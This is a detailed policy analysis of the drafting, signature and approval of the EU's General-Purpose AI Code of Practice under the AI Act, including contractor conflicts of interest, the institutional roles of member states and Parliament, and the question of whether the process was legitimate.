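The AI Office's argument was about who would have to follow the list. The Act defines systemic risk for every provider, but only signatories commit to the Code. If the Code settled what the term meant, a company that had not signed might use a different definition. The AI Office wanted a single interpretation for everyone, which the Commission's guidelines on the Act could provide.

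This is a reasonable concern, but the AI Office itself quoted two passages of the Act that support the opposite view. Under Article 56, a code should help identify the types of systemic risk, and under Recital 116, it should help establish a list of them. The guidelines could have explained the legal definition while the Code listed the risks, which would have respected both parts of the law.

The choice also affected who controlled the list. The chairs wrote the Code, but the Commission writes its own guidelines. At that point the mandatory list had five risks:

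- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination
- loss of human oversight of AI

Participants had until 15 January to comment on a list that might soon move to a different document with a different author. A campaign group with one person following the Code could not easily judge how much time to spend on the list.

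The list stayed in the Code, and in the third draft the chairs put it in an appendix to the safety section. The chairs may have persuaded the AI Office, or officials may have changed their minds. The box is a rare public sign that the AI Office and the chairs had not agreed on what the Code should cover.

### The training data template

The AI Office went further with the public summary of training content and wrote the template for it in-house.

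The Act supports two readings. Article 53 requires providers to use a template from the AI Office, but Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code. In its call, the AI Office sensibly planned to combine the two by having the template set a minimum to which the Code could add detail. It also made the summary one of Working Group 1's topics. But none of the Code's three chapters covers the summary, so the template became the only document on the subject.

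Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law requires every provider to fill in the summary template and publish the result. A company that declines to sign the Code because it dislikes the copyright chapter must still publish the summary.

For authors, the template was at least as important as the copyright chapter. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a title-by-title list of the works used, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. But the chairs did not control the template. Participants could comment on it only once, on a preliminary outline, whereas the Code went through three public drafts.

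There is a good case for keeping the template in-house. A form that every company must use by law should probably come from a public authority rather than 13 unpaid experts, and the Commission planned to discuss it with member states and Parliament before adopting it. It is less clear why the Code could not have added optional detail, as the AI Office had planned. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since the chairs were already struggling to finish the rest.

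### What the contractors did

The AI Office also had help from three outside organisations, which the Commission hired under a 2022 framework contract to support the drafting. They were the French consultancy Wavestone, which led the group, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

In its call, the AI Office had described the work for contractors as "logistical and administrative", such as coordinating stakeholder engagement and "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors dealt with stakeholders, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions. They said the contractors would also review or summarise written comments for use in the drafting.

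Summarising is the most important task because the chairs had so much to read. A researcher's correspondence with the Commission on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, gives approximate numbers for some of the feedback forms.

| Draft | General form | Separate form for Working Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 354 | None mentioned |
| Second | 229 | 150 |
| Third | 158 | 107 |

That is almost 1,000 completed forms, and most of the chairs had other jobs. Suppose 30 of the 150 respondents who commented on the second draft's risk list each wrote a paragraph asking the chairs to keep discrimination on the mandatory list, and three companies each sent five pages of legal argument for removing it. A summariser could write that most respondents who mentioned discrimination wanted to keep it, or that respondents disagreed and some had raised legal objections. Both summaries would be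 accurate, but they might lead a chair who read nothing else to different decisions.

The summaries do not appear to be public, and nobody has published an example of a slanted one. The chairs could check the original comments, though it isn't known how often they did. Corporate Europe Observatory asked Wavestone which tasks the group carried out, but Wavestone declined to say, citing its customers' "right to privacy". The Commission could specify those tasks, because the correspondence indicates that it holds the contract and the inception, progress and final reports.

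### The conflict of interest complaint

The three contractors also had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published these in April 2025.

| Contractor | Reported ties |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
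| Intellera | The consultancy Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture called itself "a key partner" of technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. |
| CEPS | Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, and could contribute to its research priorities. |

Wavestone's ties are the most direct, because it earned money by helping businesses use a product built on general-purpose models. According to earlier press coverage, it had no providers of such models among its clients. That could be true if the French companies were the clients and Microsoft was only a partner, but it omits the partnership, which is what matters here. Intellera's ties came from its new owner, and a check in 2022 could not have found them. If each of the five companies paid CEPS a fee in the stated range,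 CEPS received between €75,000 and €150,000 a year from them in total. Membership of a think tank is also a much looser relationship than selling a company's products.

These ties could have biased the contractors toward either light rules or complicated ones. A consultancy that helps clients adopt Copilot has a reason to prefer light rules for Microsoft. But Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules increase demand for that advice.

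The legal test is in the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU institutions spend money. Under the passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the Commission should reject a contractor if a conflicting interest "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" independently, impartially and objectively. A tie to Microsoft therefore matters only if it threatens the contractor's ability to do the particular job that way. A firm with such ties could probably pass the test if it only scheduled meetings, but the conflict is a much more serious concern if the firm summarises comments from Microsoft and its critics.

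Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, gave the two groups a cautious assessment. He said the Commission had wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties did not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest. But he thought these ties could compromise the consultants, and that the arrangement might be a political or democratic problem even if it was legal. He considered it important to know whether the contractors had declared the ties and whether the Commission had accepted them or made its own checks.

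The Commission had asked bidders whether they had a conflict of interest, but their answers are not public. Wavestone did not answer the investigators' questions about conflicting interests, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond at all. The Commission had not replied by the time the investigation was published. The denial that Kroet later reported was about unequal access for companies, not the contractors. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in early June the two groups said the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions.

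They then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reported that they would file the complaint on 4 June 2025. The complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which they said had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a "vested commercial interest". That is stricter than the test in the Financial Regulation, because it would exclude a consultancy even if the interest could not affect its work.

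The complaint had a precedent. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the case of BlackRock, the investment company that the Commission hired for a study on sustainable banking rules. Keating, in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*, reported that the Ombudsman faulted the Commission for not considering conflicts of interest adequately. If the same approach applies here, the Commission's checks matter more than whether any summary was actually biased. (The inquiry in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) was a separate one.)

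### Why member states had little influence

The AI Office had promised in its call to involve member states closely "all along the process". Member states took part mainly through the AI Board, which had a steering group of national experts on general-purpose models. Parliament had its own working group on the AI Act. The table shows when these bodies met while the chairs were writing the code.

| Date | Meeting | Stage of the drafting |
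|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2024 | AI Board | Public consultation still open |
| 24 October 2024 | Parliament's working group | Three weeks before the first draft |
| 27 November 2024 | Board's steering group, first meeting | One day before comments on the first draft closed |
| 10 December 2024 | AI Board | Nine days before the second draft |
| 11 December 2024 | Parliament's working group | Eight days before the second draft |
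| Late January 2025 (planned) | Board's steering group | After comments on the second draft closed |
| 24 March 2025 | AI Board | Six days before comments on the third draft closed |
| 3 April 2025 (planned) | Briefing for the Board and its steering group | Four days after comments on the third draft closed |
| 30 April 2025 | Parliament's working group | Chairs writing the final version |
| 17 June 2025 | Parliament's working group | One week before the press reported on a revised draft |
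| 30 June 2025 | AI Board | Ten days before publication |

The steering group started too late. By its first meeting, on 27 November, the chairs had already met providers in a workshop, published a draft and held a full round of working group meetings. The European Commission described the meeting as a presentation of that draft. The Board's subgroups had no agreed terms of reference until 10 December, according to the Commission's *Second meeting AI Board*. That left nine days before the next draft, and national experts often have to consult several ministries before they can take a position.

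National authorities could do even less. The AI Office could have invited them to help draw up the Code, but none was operating before the drafting ended. Member states had until August 2025 to designate them.

In the Board's minutes from spring 2025, the European Commission recorded that several governments on the Board wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. Board members also welcomed the changes in the third draft, so they seem to have objected more to the process than to the text.

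Governments still had some power, because the Board would help decide at the end whether the Code was adequate. Companies had evidently noticed this, since Google and Microsoft sent their papers on discrimination to member states, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope wrote to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. The chairs also had a reason to avoid anything that many governments would reject. Such influence can keep a rule out of a text but is much less useful for getting a specific sentence in. France, Germany and Italy had probably come up with the idea of codes in 2023, but they had little visible part in writing the first one.

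The US government intervened more openly. In April 2025 the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU opposing the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter arrived after the last scheduled round of comments, while the chairs were writing the final version. The Commission went ahead with the Code, but it is not known whether the letter affected the wording.

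### What Parliament did

The European Parliament was involved in every round of drafting, although Article 56 does not mention it. Its working group drew its members from the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. The AI Office may have involved Parliament to avoid another conflict, after MEPs attacked its original plan in the summer of 2024. Parliament could not veto the Code, but it could question the Commission in public and had helped write the law that the Code was supposed to explain.

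On 11 December 2024 the chairs presented their work to the group. The next day Brando Benifei, the group's co-chair, told the internal market committee what the group wanted. Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* lists three requests. The group wanted stronger rules on sharing information, so that others could check models for bias and compliance with data protection law. It also wanted a clearer method for defining systemic risk, and it asked that providers have an independent expert assess both those risks and the providers' handling of them.

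The second draft came out a week later and included a commitment on external risk assessment and a new explanation of how the chairs had chosen the systemic risks. Both fit what the group had asked for, but the chairs had probably been working on them already, because a week was very short for so much new text.

The third draft gives better evidence of Parliament's influence. After the chairs moved discrimination off the mandatory list, eight current and former MEPs wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern", and by June the chairs had moved partway towards their position. Civil society groups had made the same objection, so the MEPs may not have been solely responsible, but several of them had helped negotiate the Act, and the chairs would have found it hard to dismiss their view of what it meant.

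The working group followed the Code closely. The European Parliament lists five reports from the group to committee between January and May 2025, and another on the meetings of 30 April and 17 June. MEPs still complained in July that they lacked access to the final text. But on 16 July, Parliament's lead members on the AI Act received the published Code fairly warmly, calling it a compromise that kept the core protections.

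## How the Code was finished, signed and approved, and how the method was reused

After written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the chairs took 102 days to produce the final Code. That was longer than the two earlier revisions combined, and most participants saw no new text in that time.

### From the last comments to publication

When the third draft came out in March, the European Commission told participants that this was the last drafting round and that the final Code should be ready in May. It offered workshops for providers, civil society and downstream industry, and for the member state experts in the AI Board's steering group. People could therefore still talk to the chairs in April and May, but only about the March text.

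The Code was not finished by the legal deadline of 2 May. The Commission had already moved its estimate to May or June in a consultation document on its own guidelines for providers, which Euronews reported on at the end of April. The Code was not finished by the end of June either.

There was no fourth public draft, although some accounts could give that impression. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament, calls the July text the "fourth and final version". *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief, says that participants gave feedback "across four iterations". Both counts are defensible, since the finished Code was the fourth version and there were four rounds of written feedback if the 2024 consultation counts as the first. But participants in general could not comment in writing on the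 version that became final, though model providers had reportedly seen a revised draft by 24 June.

The closing Plenary planned for the spring seems to have become the joint closing event at the start of July. Unless the organisers handed out the new text there, most attendees could react only to a description of it. Publication was about a week away, so even a good objection would probably have come too late.

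The gap mattered because the text kept changing. Earlier drafts had provisions to protect whistleblowers. Soder and Prović found that the final text refers only to the existing EU whistleblowing directive, which probably wouldn't protect a company's employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. A campaigner who had supported the March wording had no reason to defend it in May, because she didn't know the chairs were going to cut it.

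On 10 July the European Commission announced that it had "received" the final version of the Code from the 13 experts. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Andrews, instead called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She was inviting companies to sign, which may explain her wording.

### Signatures

The chairs' text had no legal effect when it came out. Companies still had to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board still had to find it adequate. The Act sets no order for these steps. Andrews expected the official endorsement to come before the signatures, but the two ran in parallel. According to CADE's *AI office opens signature process for General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office invited providers to sign and promised to publish their names from 1 August, the day before the duties on providers began to apply.

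To sign, a company completed a form and emailed it to the AI Office. The form let the company reserve the right to opt out within a certain period, a sensible precaution for those that had to decide before they knew whether the authorities would accept the Code. The Commission didn't publish its guidelines on which companies and models the duties covered until 18 July, so companies had only two weeks to read them together with the Code.

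On 1 August Euronews counted 26 first signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and smaller European companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral AI. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal makes that accusation hard to accept as stated, though companies did have strong incentives to sign, including the prospect of lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

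The current list, on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names 21 companies that have signed the full Code, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That is four or five fewer than in August 2025, depending on whether the original 26 included xAI. The Commission warns that new signatories may take a while to appear, but that can't explain why the total has fallen. Some companies may have withdrawn or merged, or the AI Office may have decided that they were not providers.

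Which companies have signed probably matters more than the fall in their number. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are still signatories. Meta is still missing, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta and Apple were on the reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops, but neither has signed. The AI Office had invited companies because they would have to follow the law, whether or not they had promised to use the Code, so a company could argue for softer rules at every workshop and then decline to sign.

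### The adequacy assessments

On 1 August, 22 days after publication, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed in separate documents that the Code was adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* summarises the Commission's opinion, in which the Commission found that the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The Commission left the Code open to later monitoring, evaluation and changes.

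The assessment tested whether the Code's content covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the Board did not have to examine who had taken part, who had seen which draft or how the chairs had dealt with comments, so we can learn little about the process from the result. Whether approval can make up for procedural faults is a separate question.

It was not literally true that the Code alone "covers the obligations", because none of its three chapters covers the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. The AI Office filled that gap with its own template.

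The old wording also gave the AI Office and the Board the joint job of assessing whether the Code was adequate, without saying what would happen if they disagreed. If the Board had found the Code inadequate and the AI Office had found it adequate, their disagreement would have caused serious confusion the day before the duties began. Both found the Code adequate, so they did not have to resolve this.

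### Whether everything was settled before 10 July

The co-chair for copyright later concluded that the main actors must have resolved their most serious objections before publication, because the signatures and assessments could not otherwise have followed within three weeks. He was in a good position to know, and much of the record is consistent with his conclusion. The AI Office had advised the chairs throughout, the Board had met on 30 June, and providers had reportedly seen a near-final text in June and then attended a workshop on the benefits of signing it.

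The three-week approval is weaker evidence of support for the text than it looks, because the Commission and the Board could have disliked the text and still thought the alternative was worse. The duties would apply from 2 August regardless, so they had to decide by then if companies were to have an approved code to rely on. Nobody could amend the text at that stage, and rejecting it would have left the Commission to write common rules of its own.

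A company's signature likewise shows only that it preferred signing to the alternatives, not that it agreed with the text. The Commission had also made signing easier. Marcelin and Apraxine note that in July it ruled out pausing the Act's legal deadlines but was willing to discuss when the Code should take effect, and suggested the end of 2025. It then gave signatories their one-year grace period.

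Parliament's reaction helps test the inference. On 9 July a group of MEPs including Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara protested against late cuts to the text. A week later, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025), the same two men welcomed the Code as co-chairs of Parliament's working group. The text had not changed in between, so they had evidently decided that the Code was worth supporting even though they had not got what they wanted. Companies and governments could have reached the same decision just as quickly.

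Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. If the chairs knew what Meta would accept, they were either unable or unwilling to keep the Code within those limits.

The inference is therefore strongest for the Commission, which worked with the chairs throughout and could have stopped a text it considered unlawful. It is plausible for the largest companies that signed in full, because they had the early draft and the lawyers to study it. It is mostly a guess for the member states, because several governments had asked for more consultation that spring and may have approved the Code on 1 August without getting it.

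### What "approved" meant

The Act attached legal benefits to an "approved" code, but Article 56(6) described two procedures and did not make clear which one counted as approval.

Besides the adequacy assessment, the Commission could use an implementing act to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of experts appointed by the member states would have examined the Commission's draft and could have rejected it by a qualified majority.

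Read literally, only the second procedure was approval, because only the sentence describing it used that word. The Commission's questions and answers seemed to support this reading, since they linked the ability to demonstrate compliance to approval by implementing act. Law firms were unsure how the two procedures fitted together. In *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (July 2025), Covington expected the AI Office and the Board to approve the Code through an adequacy decision, after which the Commission would formally adopt it through an implementing act.

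The Commission took the other view in its guidelines of 18 July, writing that a provider could demonstrate compliance by following a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate, without an implementing act.

A decent argument for this comes from the EU's data protection law, which also has codes and also uses the phrase "general validity". Under that law, a supervisory authority first approves a code, and the Commission may then, as a separate step, give it general validity. If the drafters of the AI Act borrowed from that law, as the wording suggests, the adequacy assessment corresponds to the first step and the implementing act to the optional second one. The argument is not conclusive, because the drafters could have copied the distinction clearly and didn't.

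If the literal reading was right, no approved code existed in August 2025, and every signatory was relying on a document that lacked the promised legal effect. The risk was small in practice because the Commission, the only body that could enforce these duties, had said in writing that the assessment was enough, and it couldn't fine providers until August 2026.

It is even harder to say what general validity would have added, since the Act did not define it. There are at least two possible readings:

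- **The strong reading.** The Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, for companies that had signed and for those that hadn't. Meta could no longer have designed its own method and defended it. That would have turned a voluntary code into something close to binding law, which is a lot to hang on two undefined words.
- **The weak reading.** The phrase would have added very little. In data protection law, general validity can extend a code across the whole EU. The AI Office and the Board already work at EU level, so their assessment was never limited to one country.

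The strong reading at least gives the sentence an effect, and it would explain why member states had to have a say. But it fits badly with the Act's provision that providers who do not follow a code may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The question never reached a court, and a ruling is no longer needed.

### One code or three

Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may sign only the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which were written for all providers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which was written for the most capable models. The article does not mention this option.

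If the three chapters form a single approved code, xAI has arguably not adhered to it, because it accepted only one chapter, and it might then get no benefit. This problem does not arise if each chapter is a separate code, because xAI adhered to one of them.

The documents are inconsistent about whether the Code is a single code or several. The Act sometimes refers to "codes" and sometimes to "the full code". Each chapter describes itself as part of "this Code of Practice", and the signature form commits a company to the Code as a whole. But the Commission published three files and describes them as "separately authored".

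The Commission settled the matter in practice by accepting xAI's signature. It says that xAI must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means". Under the Commission's guidelines, any company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code for that subject only. By the same logic, a provider should be able to sign only the Copyright chapter or only the Transparency chapter, although the authorities assessed the Code as a whole.

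xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter suits almost everyone who could challenge it. xAI gets credit for the chapter it likes, and the Commission gets a partial signature instead of none. The people the other chapters were meant to help lose out. Authors had spent months arguing over the copyright rules, and a company could now decline them and still get the benefits of the safety chapter. If xAI had signed nothing, authors would have been worse off only in that xAI would have had no link to the Code, since the law requires it to have a copyright policy either way.

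### The legal position in late 2026

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to approve the Code by implementing act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, removed that power from 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start fining providers.

The amending law gives its reasons in a recital. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance, so the legislators thought it unnecessary to approve them by implementing act. Providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". Recitals are not binding, but this one confirms the reading that the Commission had adopted a year earlier. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about companies' authorised representatives, where it almost certainly means Article 55(2). The legislators were in a hurry again.)

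The copy of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu may confuse readers because it prints both the new paragraph 6 and the old one, including the deleted sentence on implementing acts.

The amendment also made the Commission the sole assessor of codes, so a disagreement with the Board would no longer cause a deadlock. The member states gave up both their joint role in the assessment and the committee vote that an implementing act would have required. They may not have minded much, since their governments agreed to the amendment in the Council.

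The Commission can no longer raise a code to a higher legal status, but under paragraph 9 it may still replace a code with common rules, by implementing act, if the code turns out to be inadequate.

The first of the Commission's two-yearly reviews of the Code is due by around July 2027, and there is no public sign that it has begun. Article 56 ties reviews partly to "emerging standards", and harmonised standards for general-purpose models still seem to be some way off. The Code was meant as a stopgap until those standards are ready, so it may need at least one revision before then.

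Meanwhile, a smaller group, the Signatory Taskforce, discusses how to apply the Code. The signatories set it up, the AI Office chairs it, and its rules of procedure and list of members are published. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it first met at the end of January 2026 and would coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. Signatories need somewhere to ask what the Code means, but many of its terms are open to interpretation, and a shared understanding between the companies and their regulator could end up mattering as much as a new draft would. Authors' associations and campaign groups can't sign the Code, so they have no obvious route into the group.

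### The code on marking AI-generated content

In September 2025, two months after the general-purpose Code came out, the AI Office began reusing the method for the first code of practice under Article 50 of the Act. That article requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output so that machines can detect it. It also requires deployers, the companies and bodies that use such systems, to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

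| | General-purpose AI Code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Call for participants, 30 July 2024 | September 2025 |
| Publication | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Time before the duties applied | About three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Participants | Nearly 1,000 at the start | Over 187 |
| Independent experts | 13 | 6 |
| Public drafts before the final text | 3 | 2 |
| Parts | 3 chapters | 2 sections |
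| Signatories | 26 at first, now 21 in full and 1 in part | About 190 by the end of July 2026 |

The core of the method stayed the same. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary text written by independent experts appointed by the AI Office, with three rounds of consultation and a review at least every two years. Companies, academics, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part again. The Commission would not have reused the method so soon if it had considered the first attempt a failure, though it also had little time to devise another.

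The timetable was less tight. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the Commission consulted on two drafts in the six months before publication. Companies then had about seven weeks to read the final text before the duties began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. However, the adequacy assessment was again to follow publication, so companies could be asked to sign before they knew the result.

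The work was also divided more cleanly. The general-purpose Code began with four working groups that did not match the Act, although its three final chapters did. The new code has one section for providers and one for deployers, each based on a single paragraph of Article 50. A company may sign only the section that applies to it, which avoids the doubt that xAI's signature raised. The experts also separated measures that the law requires from purely voluntary ones. Technology companies had complained that the first Code went beyond the Act, and this separation makes it easier to check whether the new one does.

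Provider access is harder to compare. The Commission's description of the second process does not mention separate workshops for providers during the drafting, though there may have been some. The legal case for them would have been weaker, because Article 50 does not say that providers "participate" while others "support", and its duties also fall on deployers, which can include newspapers and public bodies. The Commission did plan information sessions for interested providers and deployers, with guidance on how to sign. It announced these when the text was already public, whereas the 2025 workshop on the benefits of signing took place before publication.

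Little can be inferred from the number of signatures. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* gives a total more than seven times the first Code's initial 26, but far more organisations use generative AI than develop general-purpose models. Labelling a deepfake is also much easier than running a risk management system for a frontier model. The second process may have gone more smoothly largely because its subject was smaller and simpler, and the AI Office has not yet tried its improved procedure on a subject as contested as the first Code's.

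## Whether the process was a legitimate way to make rules

No company has to sign the Code, and signing creates no presumption of compliance. People drafting a purely private text with so little legal force would have almost no obligations to the public. A trade association, for example, can write its code of ethics in private.

But the Commission asked for this Code, chose its drafters, helped judge the result and now uses it in enforcing a binding law. The Code also affects many people who can never sign it, such as authors and firms that build on other companies' models. It seems reasonable that the more a voluntary text works like law, the more its drafting should resemble lawmaking. How far the Code works like law, and how closely its drafting resembled lawmaking, are open to dispute.

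### Three kinds of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, and applied them to the EU in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Rules have input legitimacy if they reflect what the people living under them want, which depends on who had a say. Output legitimacy comes from solving people's problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added a third kind, which she called "throughput" legitimacy. It depends on how openly, fairly and competently decision-makers turn what people tell them into rules, and whether anyone can hold them to account.

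A process can do well on one of these and badly on another. Engineers who meet in secret may write excellent fire safety rules without consulting tenants. Schmidt argued that strong input can partly make up for weak output, and vice versa. Schmidt also argued that good procedure can't replace either, but bad procedure can damage both.

The distinction helps because people who argued about the Code often had different kinds of legitimacy in mind. The figure of nearly 1,000 participants is a decent response to the complaint that the AI Office consulted too few people, but it doesn't address the complaint that model companies saw a late draft that others didn't.

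Output legitimacy is the hardest to judge so far. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, and it will take longer to find out whether the Code has made companies manage risks better. The case for it so far is that the Code existed before the duties began and that most of the largest Western developers signed it. That spared companies from guessing what "adequate" meant, but a weak code could have done the same.

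### Four ways to write detailed rules

The Act's general duties had to be spelled out in more detail, so it makes more sense to compare the drafting process with the other ways the EU could have done this than with an ideal process. The main alternatives were a harmonised standard, an implementing act, and a code written by the industry itself, as under EU data protection and platform law.

| Method | Who drafts | Who must agree | What the public can read | Who can challenge it |
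|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committees of a European standards body, with many members from companies | The committee, by consensus, then the national standards bodies, by vote | Drafts during a public comment period; the final text, often for a fee | A member state or the European Parliament, by objecting to the Commission |
| Industry code of conduct | Companies or their associations | The companies; under data protection law, also a supervisory authority | The final code | Under data protection law, those affected by the authority's decision, in a national court |
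| Implementing act | Commission officials | A committee of member states, which can reject the draft | Usually a draft, open to comments for four weeks; the committee's votes; the final text | Member states, Parliament and some of those directly affected, in the EU courts |
| The Code | 13 independent experts | The AI Office and the AI Board, once the text was finished | Three drafts, the final text and the adequacy assessment | No dedicated route |

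The Code's drafting was easier to take part in than standard-setting or industry self-regulation usually is. Academics could join by showing their publications, and anyone could answer the first consultation. People normally join standards work through a national standards body, often for a fee, and then have to attend meetings for years, although the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires standards bodies to encourage small firms and consumer groups to take part. Companies that write their own code have even more control than standards bodies over whom they listen to.

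The process also did fairly well on publishing the text, since anyone could read three full drafts for free. It did worse on publishing the reasons, because the AI Office appears never to have released the minutes it had promised from the provider workshops. By contrast, the committee behind an implementing act has to issue summary records of its meetings.

The biggest difference is that a standards committee needs consensus, meaning that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, while the 13 chairs could proceed without it. The authors' federations could have used a consensus rule to make the drafters deal with their objection to robots.txt. But Google and Meta, with far more staff to send to meetings, could have used the same rule, and the Code might still be unfinished.

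An implementing act has the clearest lines of responsibility. Officials write it, governments vote on it, and Parliament can formally warn that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. Civil society has much less say, because it gets four weeks to comment on a nearly finished draft instead of three rounds of drafting.

The drafting of AI standards, which critics of the Code sometimes treat as the procedure it should have followed, has also drawn complaints. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, decided a case about how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in that work. She found no maladministration, according to the case details published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she still asked the Commission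 for improvements.

### Whether the Code needed binding rules of procedure

Martin Ebers, a law professor who specialises in AI, made the most developed legal case against the process in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published on a blog about constitutional law. He was writing on 8 April, about the third draft. His argument has four steps:

1. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law", although private bodies write them.
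2. The Code would have similar effects, because it would create a presumption of conformity and shape how the Commission enforced the Act.
3. The Court would therefore treat the Code as part of EU law too, and the drafting would have to respect the rule of law.
4. It did not, because a regulation governs how standards bodies work, while the Code had only the vague invitation in Article 56.

The first step is correct. In the leading case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder blamed a supplier's rock for cracks in a Dublin youth centre, and the contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private standards body. The Court of Justice said it could, because the standard implemented an EU law, the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and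 the standard took legal effect only after the Commission had published a reference to it.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission refused. The Court annulled the refusal, reasoning that standards with such effects are part of EU law and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. It also noted that although following a standard is formally voluntary, other ways of proving compliance can be so difficult and expensive that a company has little choice in practice.

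The second step is mistaken, because codes of practice don't create that presumption. This removes the most obvious similarity, but the others mostly remain. The Commission initiated the Code and followed it throughout, and the adequacy assessment did much the same job as publishing a reference to a standard. The Court's remark about difficult and expensive alternatives also applies to a company that declines to sign and has to devise its own method.

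The Code may therefore be part of EU law even though Ebers was wrong about the presumption. The co-chair for copyright, who defends the process, also thinks the Code became part of EU law through the adequacy assessment. No court has ruled on this question.

The third step is the weakest because neither judgment was about how to draft a standard. The first meant that the Court could interpret the text, and the second that the public could read it. The Code meets the second requirement because the Commission published it online for free. Neither judgment required balanced participation, published minutes or a right to reply. EU legislators chose to include some safeguards of that kind in the 2012 regulation, but they could choose differently for codes.

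An older judgment, *Meroni* (1958), may suit the argument better. The Court held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. The chairs had plenty of discretion, for example over which risks every signatory had to assess. The Commission could answer that the chairs only proposed a text and that public bodies decided whether to accept it. The strength of that answer depends on how carefully those bodies examined the text, which they approved 22 days after it was published.

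The fourth step of Ebers's argument is stronger. His claim that the process had "no structured rules" goes too far, because the AI Office did set working rules in its July 2024 call. But they were the AI Office's own rules, and nobody else could enforce them. A participant who never received minutes of the provider workshops could only complain that the AI Office had not kept a promise, whereas she could have pointed to a breach of the law if a regulation had required the minutes.

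His factual claims about who took part are weaker. In the Verfassungsblog article, he wrote that the drafting was happening "without input from the European Parliament, and without oversight from Member States". By then the chairs had presented their work to Parliament's working group, and the group's co-chair had listed the changes the group wanted. The first claim is therefore wrong, unless "input" means a formal role, which Article 56 does not give Parliament.

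The claim about member states is more accurate. Governments followed the drafting through the AI Board, but attending presentations is a weak form of oversight, and several governments wanted more consultation. The Board's only formal power was to help assess the finished text.

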